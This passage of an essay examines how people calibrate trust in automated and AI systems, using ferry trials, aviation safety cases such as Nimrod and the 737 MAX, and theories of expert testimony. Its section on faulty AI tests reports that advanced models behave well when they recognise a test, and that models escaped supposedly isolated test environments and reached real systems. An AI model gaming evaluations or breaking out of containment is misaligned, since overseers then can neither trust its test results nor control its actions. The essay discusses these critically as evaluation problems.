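Confidence displays and explanations appear with the advice, which may already have influenced the user by the time she reads them, as Morey and colleagues suspected happened with the nurses. A cognitive forcing function is meant to prevent this by interrupting quick, intuitive judgement. The system might make the user wait for its recommendation or show it only when she asks. In a stricter version, she has to record her own answer first.

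In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues ran a well-known early experiment on this idea, in which non-experts chose meals with an AI system's help. Mehrotra and colleagues report that the forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. But people using the AI with these functions still did worse than the AI alone.

These two results are compatible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system gives 80 correct and 20 wrong answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Without forcing, a user follows 18 of the 20 wrong answers. With forcing, she follows only 10 and corrects the other 10. But thinking for herself also leads her to reject 15 of the 80 correct answers. She ends up with 75 right answers (65 + 10), 5 fewer than if she had accepted everything.

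Mistakes are seldom equally serious, so this is not necessarily an argument for leaving such decisions to the AI. If the ten mistakes she corrects would each have sent a patient home with a life-threatening illness, and the 15 she adds each lead to an unnecessary blood test, the hospital should prefer her 75 right answers to the system's 80. Her score is also an average over cases like those in the test, and a person who still thinks about each case may notice when the cases change.

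A timer delays every case, however. A 30-second wait for each of 60 scans takes half an hour of a doctor's day. The timer also doesn't make her look at the scan, so she can spend the wait answering messages. Naiseh and colleagues instead used a message to warn users who were spending less time than expected reading the explanation, and found that this nudge helped people calibrate their trust. It causes less delay because it appears only when someone hurries. But a hurried doctor may soon learn to avoid the message by leaving the page open longer without reading it.

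Recording an answer first is probably the best of these steps for an important decision, because it shows what the user thought before the advice influenced her. The hospital could later compare her first and final answers with the correct diagnoses to see whether the program makes her diagnoses more or less accurate. Recording an answer first is harder to enforce with a chatbot, because people usually open one to ask for the answer.

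### Practising with failures

People who have only seen a system succeed have little idea of how it fails. Johnson and colleagues trained teams before they worked with an autonomous agent. Training that emphasised the agent's shortcomings appeared to bring people's expectations and trust closer to what the agent could do. In two studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, teams with this kind of training also reported that their trust was more robust over time.

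Robust trust is an advantage only while the system remains reliable. A team that still trusts a system after one understandable error has learned something useful, but it is in danger if its trust also survives a faulty software update. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from reported trust alone, so a trial of failure training should also count how many later faults people catch.

Seeing a system fail or taking a course may not be enough to prevent blind trust. Everyone in the main evacuation experiment who had watched the robot get lost still followed it, and faulty suggestions still misled the Pakistani doctors after their course on using AI. The doctors' trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

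The effect of a single training session before people start work also fades. A ferry operator who sees a brake fault about once every two years could practise far more often if the company added simulated faults to her normal shifts. If she makes 4,400 crossings a year, 22 drills would give her a fault about once in every 200 trips. At five minutes each, they would take less than two hours a year. The company would have to run the drills at the quay or in a simulator. It would also have to tell her afterwards that the fault was not real, or she might conclude that the ferry was much less reliable than it is.

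Drills also produce evidence that the company can't get from a questionnaire. If an operator catches 21 simulated faults in her first year and 14 in her third, her attention has probably declined, even if she says she trusts the ferry as much as before.

### Checklists and second checks

A checklist doesn't depend on what people believe about the system, so it works for Kari, who distrusts the ferry, and for Lars, who trusts it for poor reasons. This makes it a good safeguard against misplaced trust, provided that each item requires an observation that could reveal a fault, which the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty did not.

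A second check can catch fewer errors if the second person sees the first one's result. Two code reviewers who each independently catch 80 percent of serious errors will together catch 96 of every 100. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approvals and accepts half of them without reading the code, he will catch only 8 of the 20 errors the first one missed, for a total of 88.

Hiding the first result therefore follows the same principle as having a doctor record her findings before she sees the program's marks. It works best when the two people also use different sources, since two officers who independently read the same faulty GPS would still agree on the wrong position. A company that requires two reviews without providing enough reviewers may get only two quick approvals, as the figures on AI-written code suggest.

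### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these remedies come from short experiments with people who had little at stake. Mehrotra and colleagues counted 46 user studies, and only three used methods other than controlled experiments, such as interviews or design sessions with experts. About two-thirds recruited participants without special expertise. In 21 of the studies, participants risked losing points, and in ten they risked missing a bonus. Only one study used a task that was itself dangerous, taking apart large vehicle batteries for recycling.

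Trust involves vulnerability, and a student who loses three points in an experiment by following bad advice is much less vulnerable than a nurse whose patient may die. The student may follow the advice out of boredom, or check everything because the experiment seems to be about checking. About a third of the studies also measured trust only once, so their results can't show the slow decline in attention that makes reliable systems risky.

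Researchers also define success differently. Some define appropriate trust by the system's performance, some by people's beliefs about its trustworthiness, and some by a calculation. Mehrotra and colleagues treat calibration as a process and appropriate trust as the state that people then maintain over a series of interactions. Many experimenters treat reliance as trust, and some look only for overtrust, so a remedy that made everyone suspicious of every system would count as a success.

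Transparency and changes to how users think could make trust more appropriate, but Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that these measures did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. Cognitive forcing changed behaviour by reducing the use of wrong advice, whereas training has mainly improved expectations and reported trust. Confidence displays calibrate trust, but they improve decisions only where the user can contribute something the AI lacks. Explanations have the least predictable effect, because some calibrate trust and others simply persuade users.

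There is less evidence from workplaces, and much of it documents the problem without testing a remedy. This is true of the studies of the Polish doctors and of the company whose programmers review AI-written code, which both observed people in their normal work. To find out whether doctors do better when they must give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a hospital could introduce this requirement in one department at a time, in random order, and compare missed diagnoses, false alarms and time per patient over several months.

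### Passengers on a real ferry

Researchers in Trondheim have studied trust outside the laboratory, on a ferry much like the imaginary one in the story of Alice and Bob. Over three weeks in September and October 2022, the milliAmpere2 made almost 500 trips across a 100-metre canal and carried more than 1,500 members of the public, according to *Lessons learned from the trial operation of an autonomous urban passenger ferry* (2024). A safety host stayed on board to take over if something went wrong.

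Petermann, Papachristos and Alsos (2023), in *Interaction Between Humans and Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 15 passengers after a ferry crossing of about three minutes. They had designed two displays for the ferry's two small screens. The simple one showed the journey's progress and the ferry's status in a word and a short description. The technical one added a map, the speed, the battery level, detected objects and details of each thruster. Thirteen passengers preferred the simple display.

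The passengers then sorted 15 pieces of information by importance on a scale from 1 to 10. The ferry's current state, such as docking or stopped for an object, averaged 9.0, and a map with the planned route averaged 8.8. The view from the ferry's laser sensor averaged only 1.9. One passenger said technical information they didn't understand made the ferry feel "rather unsafe". Some wanted the map to show nearby traffic so they could see why the ferry had stopped or changed course.

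Petermann and colleagues also asked how safe and trustworthy the ferry seemed with no information, with information from the host and with information from the screen. Without information, about half thought an unmanned ferry would be less trustworthy, and 40 percent rated it somewhat unsafe. With either source of information, nobody felt unsafe or reported low trust. The results differed little between the host and the screen, though some passengers trusted the screen more because a person can't know everything and each host interprets the data differently.

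This suggests that a message might reassure passengers about as well as an employee, at much lower cost. But the study did not assign passengers to the three conditions at random, and they could only imagine an unmanned ferry because the host was always there. The sample was also small. Even if none of 15 passengers feels unsafe, up to about 18 percent of similar passengers might, at the 95 percent confidence level. The passengers in the study had also chosen to try the ferry, mainly out of curiosity, so people as wary as Alice were probably missing.

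*A Mixed-Method Approach for Assessing User Perspectives in Autonomous Urban Ferries* (Pantelatos, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes another study, which held four sessions with local users of public transport. The participants first discussed the idea of the ferry, then tried a virtual crossing on a full-size model. Next, they took two trips on the real ferry, one ordinary and one in which a leisure boat crossed its path and made it stop, an event that might worry passengers. Two safety operators monitored the ferry and answered questions. In the last session, the participants discussed their experience and made recommendations.

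In *The Role of a Human Host Onboard of Urban Autonomous Passenger Ferries*, Pantelatos, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) found that participants considered a host on board less important as the sessions went on, though not steadily. The change was most noticeable after the virtual and real crossings. They ended up recommending a host at the quays and a ferry with a transparent superstructure. The short distance and sheltered water made it easier to consider alternatives to a permanent host.

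The participants had learned what a crossing feels like and had seen the ferry stop for a boat, but they couldn't learn from a few crossings how often it fails to stop. So their trust probably rose by more than the evidence justified, even if the ferry deserved it. They had also spent several sessions with the people responsible for the project. Pantelatos and colleagues warn that this can make participants too positive, especially if those people helped develop the ferry. The project partners were DNV, Zeabuz and the university in Trondheim, all of which have an interest in such ferries.

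The method also requires many staff for few participants. Fifteen participants needed five facilitators and technical staff during the virtual and real crossings. Interviews after ordinary rides reach more people, and *User Experience of Autonomous Ferries* draws on 164 interviews from the same public trial. One theme was whether passengers could make sense of the ferry's manoeuvres without a visible operator. A message such as "Stopping for a kayak" would give passengers an explanation, which would be informative as long as it was true.

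### Does a label follow the evidence?

The screens in Trondheim also used a green light to indicate that the ferry's systems were healthy, without further explanation. Eleven of the 15 passengers commented on the importance of system health, and Petermann and colleagues report that seeing that the systems were healthy contributed to trust. They didn't show anyone a green light on a ferry with a fault, so we can't tell from this result whether the light helped passengers judge the ferry's condition or only reassured them.

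Many things unrelated to a system's reliability affect how much people trust it. In the studies that Bach and colleagues reviewed, a smiling virtual agent and a lower-pitched voice both increased trust. Mehrotra's review describes three experiments in which a more humanlike appearance made systems seem more benevolent or trustworthy without helping people calibrate their trust, although a fourth found that it did help. A certificate could help people calibrate their trust by identifying systems that have passed a demanding test, or it could increase trust just by looking official.

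An experiment that only compares trust with and without a label can't show whether the label ties trust more closely to the evidence. Suppose that 80 of 100 ferries are sound. A strict inspector labels 76 of the sound ferries and 4 of the unsound ones, so 95 percent of the labelled ferries are sound. A lax inspector labels all 100, so 80 percent of the labelled ferries are sound. If seeing either label raises passengers' confidence that a ferry is sound from 80 to 95 percent, their trust is correct for the strict inspector's labels and 15 points too high for the lax inspector's. The experiment would record the same increase in trust for both inspectors.

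Researchers would learn more by giving some participants the strict label and others the lax one, and telling both groups how many unsound systems each inspector rejects. Labels support correct trust only if the strict label raises trust more than the lax one does. Participants who use labels as evidence should also trust a system less after seeing that it lacks the strict label, since only 4 of the 20 unlabelled ferries are sound.

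The next step would be to let participants use a labelled system that then makes mistakes. In an experiment by Albayram and colleagues, a system made spoken promises about what it could do, and people then adjusted their trust to the reliability they observed. This offers some hope that people would also adjust their trust in a labelled system. But they can do so only when failures are frequent enough to see. Passengers on a ferry that has one serious accident in 10,000 crossings would go on believing a misleading label for a long time.

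Companies have little reason to run such tests if they only want customers to trust their products. Most of the industry guidelines Mehrotra and colleagues examined were about building users' trust. Only Google's PAIR guidebook gave key advice on calibrating it, such as telling users what a system can't do and considering what happens if they trust a wrong result.

An experiment on labels should also measure whether operators keep checking. Ingrid might read the visibility sensor before every departure on an uncertified ferry, but skip it on a certified one because experts have already approved the vessel. The certificate would then have made her less safe, even though her higher trust in the ferry was deserved. This would be less likely if the certificate listed the checks it depends on, starting with a visibility reading before each departure.

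## What if the assurance itself is wrong?

A certificate that lists the checks it depends on could remind Ingrid to read the sensor, but it is only as good as the inspection behind it. Bob can't judge that inspection. He trusts the ferry because an inspector approved it. The best reason he could give for trusting the inspector is that an accreditation body approved her, and he knows even less about that body. If he accepts each approval without grounds, he has only moved his blind trust from the ferry to the people who assure it.

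### Relying on someone else's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that this kind of dependence can be rational. He believed that relativity physics was correct, although he had struggled with first-year calculus and doubted that he could ever follow the evidence. In his view, a layperson has good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it.

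Her reasons, however, are about the expert, so they add no evidence about the ferry. If Bob tells ten neighbours that an inspector found the brakes sound, eleven people may believe it, but there has been only one inspection. A chain of trust therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Sometimes no one person has all the evidence behind an assurance. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Similarly, the brake engineer on an AI-enabled ferry relies on the camera supplier's figures, and the assessor relies on both the engineer and the supplier.

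Bob could ask other experts about the inspector, but Hardwig points out that this only extends his reliance on experts. Inspecting the ferry himself would be worse, because even a mediocre expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. Hardwig's one important exception is that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is protecting colleagues. Such suspicions matter a great deal to Bob because, unlike another expert, he can't test the inspector's arguments directly.

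Hardwig later called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that this word suggests nobody could be justified in such trust. Some philosophers hold that people may accept what they hear unless they have a reason not to, but Goldman shows how easily such a reason can turn up. Someone resting in a parked car with her eyes closed hears a man describe the passing traffic. She may well believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. A passenger who learned that the inspector had never been aboard the ferry would also have a reason not to accept the inspector's assurance.

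### Goldman's five tests

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree. A hospital that buys a program for reading chest scans can use more of them than a ferry passenger can.

| Evidence about the assessor | Ferry passenger | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on both sides | Usually hears only the company's side | Can have a sceptical specialist question the assessor |
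| Agreement among experts | Can't tell whether a second approval is independent | Can ask other hospitals that ran their own tests |
| Credentials and other experts' ratings | Can look up the inspector's accreditation | Can also check whether it covers this kind of program |
| Interests and biases | Can ask who paid for the inspection | Can ask, and can pay for a second assessment |
| Track record | Has almost none to go on, because accidents are rare | Can compare the assessor's claims with later diagnoses |

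Arguments between experts can help even a listener who doesn't fully understand them. If one expert answers every objection and her rival can't answer the objections she raises, that is some sign that she knows more. Quick and smooth answers are a weaker sign, because people can learn to give them. Bob heard a detailed explanation from Carol, but nobody who disagreed with her on technical grounds was there to reply. A hospital can arrange a meeting with both sides before it signs a contract.

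Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems when one expert relies on another's judgment. Suppose that 80 of 100 ferries are sound, and that an inspector approves 90 percent of the sound ferries and 30 percent of the unsound ones. She approves 72 sound ferries and 6 unsound ones, so an approved ferry has a 92 percent chance of being sound. If a second inspector has the same error rates and judges independently, about 65 sound ferries and 2 unsound ones pass both inspections, and the chance rises to 97 percent. But if he approves whatever she approved, the chance stays at 92 percent. It also stays at 92 percent if he approves only four in five of the ferries she approved, but chooses them for reasons unrelated to whether they are sound.

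Goldman gives a general proof of this. He calls someone like the second inspector a "non-discriminating reflector", meaning a person who is just as likely to repeat another's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that his proof needs an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion could be informative if the follower chose carefully whom to follow. If the second inspector had watched several colleagues at work and picked the most thorough one, his signature would be some evidence that this colleague is good at her job. But Bob sees only the two signatures and doesn't know how the second inspector decided to sign.

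Bob could find out who paid for the inspection. Goldman considers this one of the easier things for a novice to learn, and cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38 percent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A favourable result from a sponsor with something to sell is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from one without, though the gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since companies may choose to study their most promising drugs.

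Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the right day can see whether the prediction was correct. The hospital can check an assessor's claim in the same way. Suppose the assessor claims that the scan program marks at least 90 percent of cancers, and over the next year doctors confirm cancer in 200 patients whose scans the program had read. If the program marked only 164 of them, or 82 percent, the claim is almost certainly wrong for this hospital, because a program that marked 90 percent would do this badly less than once in 1,000 such years. The true rate may be even lower than 82 percent, because the count leaves out any cancers that both the program and the doctors missed.

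The passenger can't do this with serious accidents, which are too rare. He could learn more from the frequent, smaller errors that come before accidents, such as kayaks detected late, if the company published them. Even then, he lacks the expertise to judge how many late detections are too many, so somebody would have to tell him.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the official review found that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, concluded in 2009 that a proper safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

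The Nimrod had a safety case, which took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the review's account as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. A reader who saw only this list would have had good reason to feel reassured.

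Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers. He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Bruxelles2 (2009) quotes his conclusion that writing the safety case had become essentially a "paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise".

People produced the document and consulted an adviser, as the mechanism required. But they were also supposed to look for ways the aircraft could catch fire, and they did this badly because they already believed it was safe. They reasoned as Jonas did after 300 good trips, and the record they relied on was weaker than it looked. The review found that design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989 had all contributed to the loss, so in 2001 no Nimrod with all three had been flying for more than 12 years. Risktec adds that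 earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

The independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not correct the error. The review held it partly responsible, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true, but a safety case that overlooks a serious fire hazard is defective whether or not that hazard started this fire.

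### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. It used an amended certificate because the aircraft was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air using only one sensor at a time. In both crashes that measurement was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

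After an 18-month investigation, the committee's majority staff published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The engineers had, for example, misjudged how quickly pilots would respond. Business Jet Traveler reports that the staff also criticised production pressures. The FAA had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. This long-standing practice saves the regulator effort but makes it depend on people whose employer wants the approval.

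The FAA, a public regulator, certified the 737 MAX, but the process failed to provide the independent scrutiny that a certificate is supposed to represent. An amended certificate lets a manufacturer build on the approval of earlier models. That is sensible for parts that haven't changed, but decades of experience with older 737s could show nothing about how pilots would cope with MCAS.

The Nimrod safety case missed the danger, whereas some people at Boeing had seen part of the danger with MCAS. AirInsight (2020) reports that Boeing dismissed or inadequately addressed concerns that its employees raised about the system. A more thorough search for hazards might have saved the Nimrod. At Boeing, somebody with the power to delay the aircraft would also have had to hear the concerns and act on them.

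### When an audit becomes a ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a more general version of this problem in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they often examine its internal controls instead. The organisation learns to produce records that are easy to audit. The audit then reassures outsiders, although it may reveal little about the work. When something goes wrong, people tend to demand more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing was the right tool.

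An auditor of the ferry company might confirm that the log contains a visibility reading for every departure. This check would catch an operator who left the box empty but not one who copied yesterday's number. To find out whether anyone reads the sensor, the auditor would have to compare the log with the readings stored in the sensor, or cover the sensor one morning and see whether the operator notices.

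One way to recognise a ritual is to ask whether an unsafe system would have got a different result. An inspector who approves every ferry provides no evidence that any of them is safe, whether he is copying a colleague or filling in a form. The Nimrod's safety case was close to worthless as evidence because the people who wrote it assumed from the beginning that the aircraft was safe.

Power's account doesn't show that all audits are like this, and an assessor can prove that hers is not. If a regulator gave her ten systems it knew were faulty, without telling her, and she rejected nine, her approval of another system would be some evidence that it was sound, though few customers see the results of such tests.

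### Faulty tests of AI models

AI developers rely heavily on benchmarks, standard sets of problems that let them compare models. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to repair real software, and automatic tests check whether each repair works. The benchmark is called "Verified" because human programmers screened its problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

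The benchmark has 500 problems, so at least 16 percent of them were faulty in this way. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, while memorized answers make it look better. A buyer who saw only the final score could not have known which effect was larger.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Digital Trust Council, warns that the most advanced systems are increasingly able to do this, so an evaluation may underestimate the risk of the systems that most need evaluating. The paper adds that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, no longer considers testing before release sufficient on its own.

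Suppose a model does something harmful in one real task out of 100, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, it would fail to recognise only 100, and would misbehave in about one of them. The evaluators would estimate a rate of one in 1,000, a tenth of the real rate. Running 100,000 tests would only make them more confident of the wrong figure. To correct the estimate, they would have to make the tests harder to recognise, or observe the model in real use.

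Test environments can be unsafe too. In July 2026, disclosures about tests of advanced models showed that environments developers had believed were isolated were not, and that models had reached real systems outside them. Evaluators normally assume that nothing a model does during a test can hurt anyone, and the assurance case should include this assumption like any other. Someone should try to break out of the environment before a dangerous model is tested there.

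A ferry's camera program can pass a bad test even though it doesn't register that it is being tested. If the test crossings always used the same six kayaks, the program might have learned to detect only those six, but its 300 successful detections would still look impressive in the report.

### Who checks the assessors?

Many people first suggest making assessors independent of developers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues ask for a third party with no conflict of interest with the AI industry. They recognise that an industry can also capture its certifiers, so they want public-interest governance, openness about methods and conflicts, and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same verdict. These checks are the most useful of the measures because when two certifiers disagree about the same system, at least one of them is wrong. By contrast, QinetiQ's title of independent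 adviser did not show how well it did the work.

Developers could also publish their evidence. After the crashes, DeFazio and Larsen (2020), the committee chairs who had led the investigation, asked the FAA to release the design changes, the revised pilot procedures, and all the data behind any decision to let the MAX fly again. Bob wouldn't read the data, but engineers with no connection to Boeing could, and he would benefit from their criticism. Their scrutiny would give him a much better reason to trust the plane than the photographs of crew members' relatives on the first flight.

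However, voluntary disclosure can put honest companies at a serious disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it material to use against it. A company that writes nothing down avoids this risk. Outsiders also can't tell whether a voluntary disclosure is true, so the honest company may get little credit for it. A legal duty on every developer to disclose would remove most of this disadvantage, though companies could still avoid looking for problems they would have to report.

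Incident reports provide evidence from real use, which developers can't rehearse for. Aviation and medicine have long had mandatory reporting, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States still has no standard, compulsory channel for AI failures. Reports help only if somebody connects them and has the authority to act, as the earlier Nimrod incidents show. They also come too late for the first victims, and even a warning as clear as a crash may not protect later ones. The second MAX crashed within five months of the first.

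Liability would give assessors a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong, but this incentive is weakest where the possible damage is greatest. Suppose an extra test costs $50,000 and would prevent a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $200 million accident. The test is worth $200,000 on average, so the assessor should do it. But if her assets and insurance total only $20 million, she can lose at most $20,000 on average by skipping it, so a purely self-interested assessor would skip it. Compulsory insurance could correct this, because the insurer would then have a reason to inspect the assessor. Victims would still have to prove that the assessor's mistake caused the accident, and BAE's response to the Nimrod review suggests how companies would argue.

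Competition among assessors could raise or lower standards, depending on who chooses the assessor. Suppose three assessors each approve 30 percent of unsound ferries, independently of one another.

| Rule | Unsound ferries approved | Sound ferries approved, if each assessor approves 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tries one after another until someone approves | 66% | 99.9% |
| An authority assigns one by lot | 30% | 90% |
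| All three must approve | 3% | 73% |

The same three assessors let through 66 percent of unsound ferries when the developer chooses among them and 3 percent when all three must approve. Requiring all three approvals also keeps more than a quarter of sound ferries in port and triples the cost, so it makes sense only where accidents would be very serious. Assigning one assessor at random costs no more than letting the developer choose, more than halves the number of unsound ferries in service, and prevents assessors from winning business by being lenient.

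### Certifying results

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a more ambitious reform, in which independent bodies would certify AI systems by what happens when people use them. They distinguish a system's outputs, such as its benchmark scores, from its outcomes, which are its effects on people and institutions over time. The share of tumours the scan program marks is an output, while any change in how early patients get treatment or how long they live is an outcome.

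They compared ten existing schemes, including the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits anyone. A company could therefore satisfy several of them with a harmless product that achieves nothing. The lowest tier of their certificate would rely mostly on records that responsible companies already keep, and higher tiers would require progressively stronger evidence of good outcomes. Green building certification already uses tiers. No law required the security standard SOC 2, but it spread because large customers began to demand it.

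They also argue that careful companies would benefit from such a certificate, because customers can't currently tell them from careless ones that advertise in the same words. In a 2026 survey they cite, 73 percent of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Such investors might well pay attention to a certificate they trusted.

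Certifying outcomes would make ritual much harder, because a patient's recovery is harder to fake than a completed form. It would also give novices the track records that Goldman recommends. But outcomes appear only after people have used a system, so the first users have to do without them. Rare disasters can also take years to show up. The ferry might halve commuting times for ten years, earn the highest tier, and still have a fault that would kill someone in the eleventh. For such risks, engineers still need reasons to believe that the ferry will stop, and the certificate could make passengers forget that.

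The lowest tier has a different weakness. Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer worries about cost by pointing out that leading developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records for certifiers to verify and compare. But the reliability of these records is in doubt. A certifier could confirm that a developer had run a benchmark correctly and miss that the benchmark itself was faulty. She would need to repeat some tests with problems and conditions that the developer had not seen.

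### Is assurance the only way?

Glomsrud and Bach cited no study for their claim that assurance is "the only proven and available way" to foster correct trust, though they concede that it can't guarantee trust. They describe their employer, DNV, as an industry actor focused on providing assurance, so readers can see its commercial interest. The Research Council of Norway paid for part of the work. Friedberg's figures are a good reason to ask for evidence from someone who doesn't sell assurance, though DNV's interest doesn't make the claim false.

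The best such evidence comes from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby think the safety record of commercial aircraft justifies the way engineers assure them, and the two MAX crashes don't cancel that record. But the record shows only that assurance can make aircraft safe, which is part of what Glomsrud and Bach claim. They also need evidence that passengers and operators trust the aircraft to the right degree and keep following the checks. An excellent safety record might instead lead people to trust too much and neglect the checks, as years of reliable GPS may have done with the officers of the Royal Majesty.

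The claim that assurance is the "only" way is true more or less by definition if assurance includes anything that gives people justified confidence, such as incident reports, track records and a competent friend's advice, but it is false if assurance means the systematic service that companies such as DNV provide. A hospital can learn a great deal by comparing the scan program's marks with later diagnoses, and requiring the doctor to record her own findings first can keep her checking even if nobody has certified anything.

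DNV also helps decide what good assurance is, because it writes recommended practices, and it sells services based on them. In their review of AI ethics research, Mehrotra and colleagues found that trustworthiness is a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it". A company in DNV's position has no reason to write a standard that customers could easily apply without help. Regulators, passengers and rival assessors should therefore have a say in the standard, and someone other than DNV should judge whether it works.

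DNV could supply much of the missing evidence. It could publish how often the systems it assured later had serious faults, how many of those faults its assessors had missed, and how often similar systems without assurance had serious faults. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies that ask for assurance may already be more careful than others. To avoid that problem, DNV could also let an outside body plant known faults in systems awaiting assessment and report how many its assessors find. If they found nine in ten, even Bob could judge how far to trust DNV's approval.
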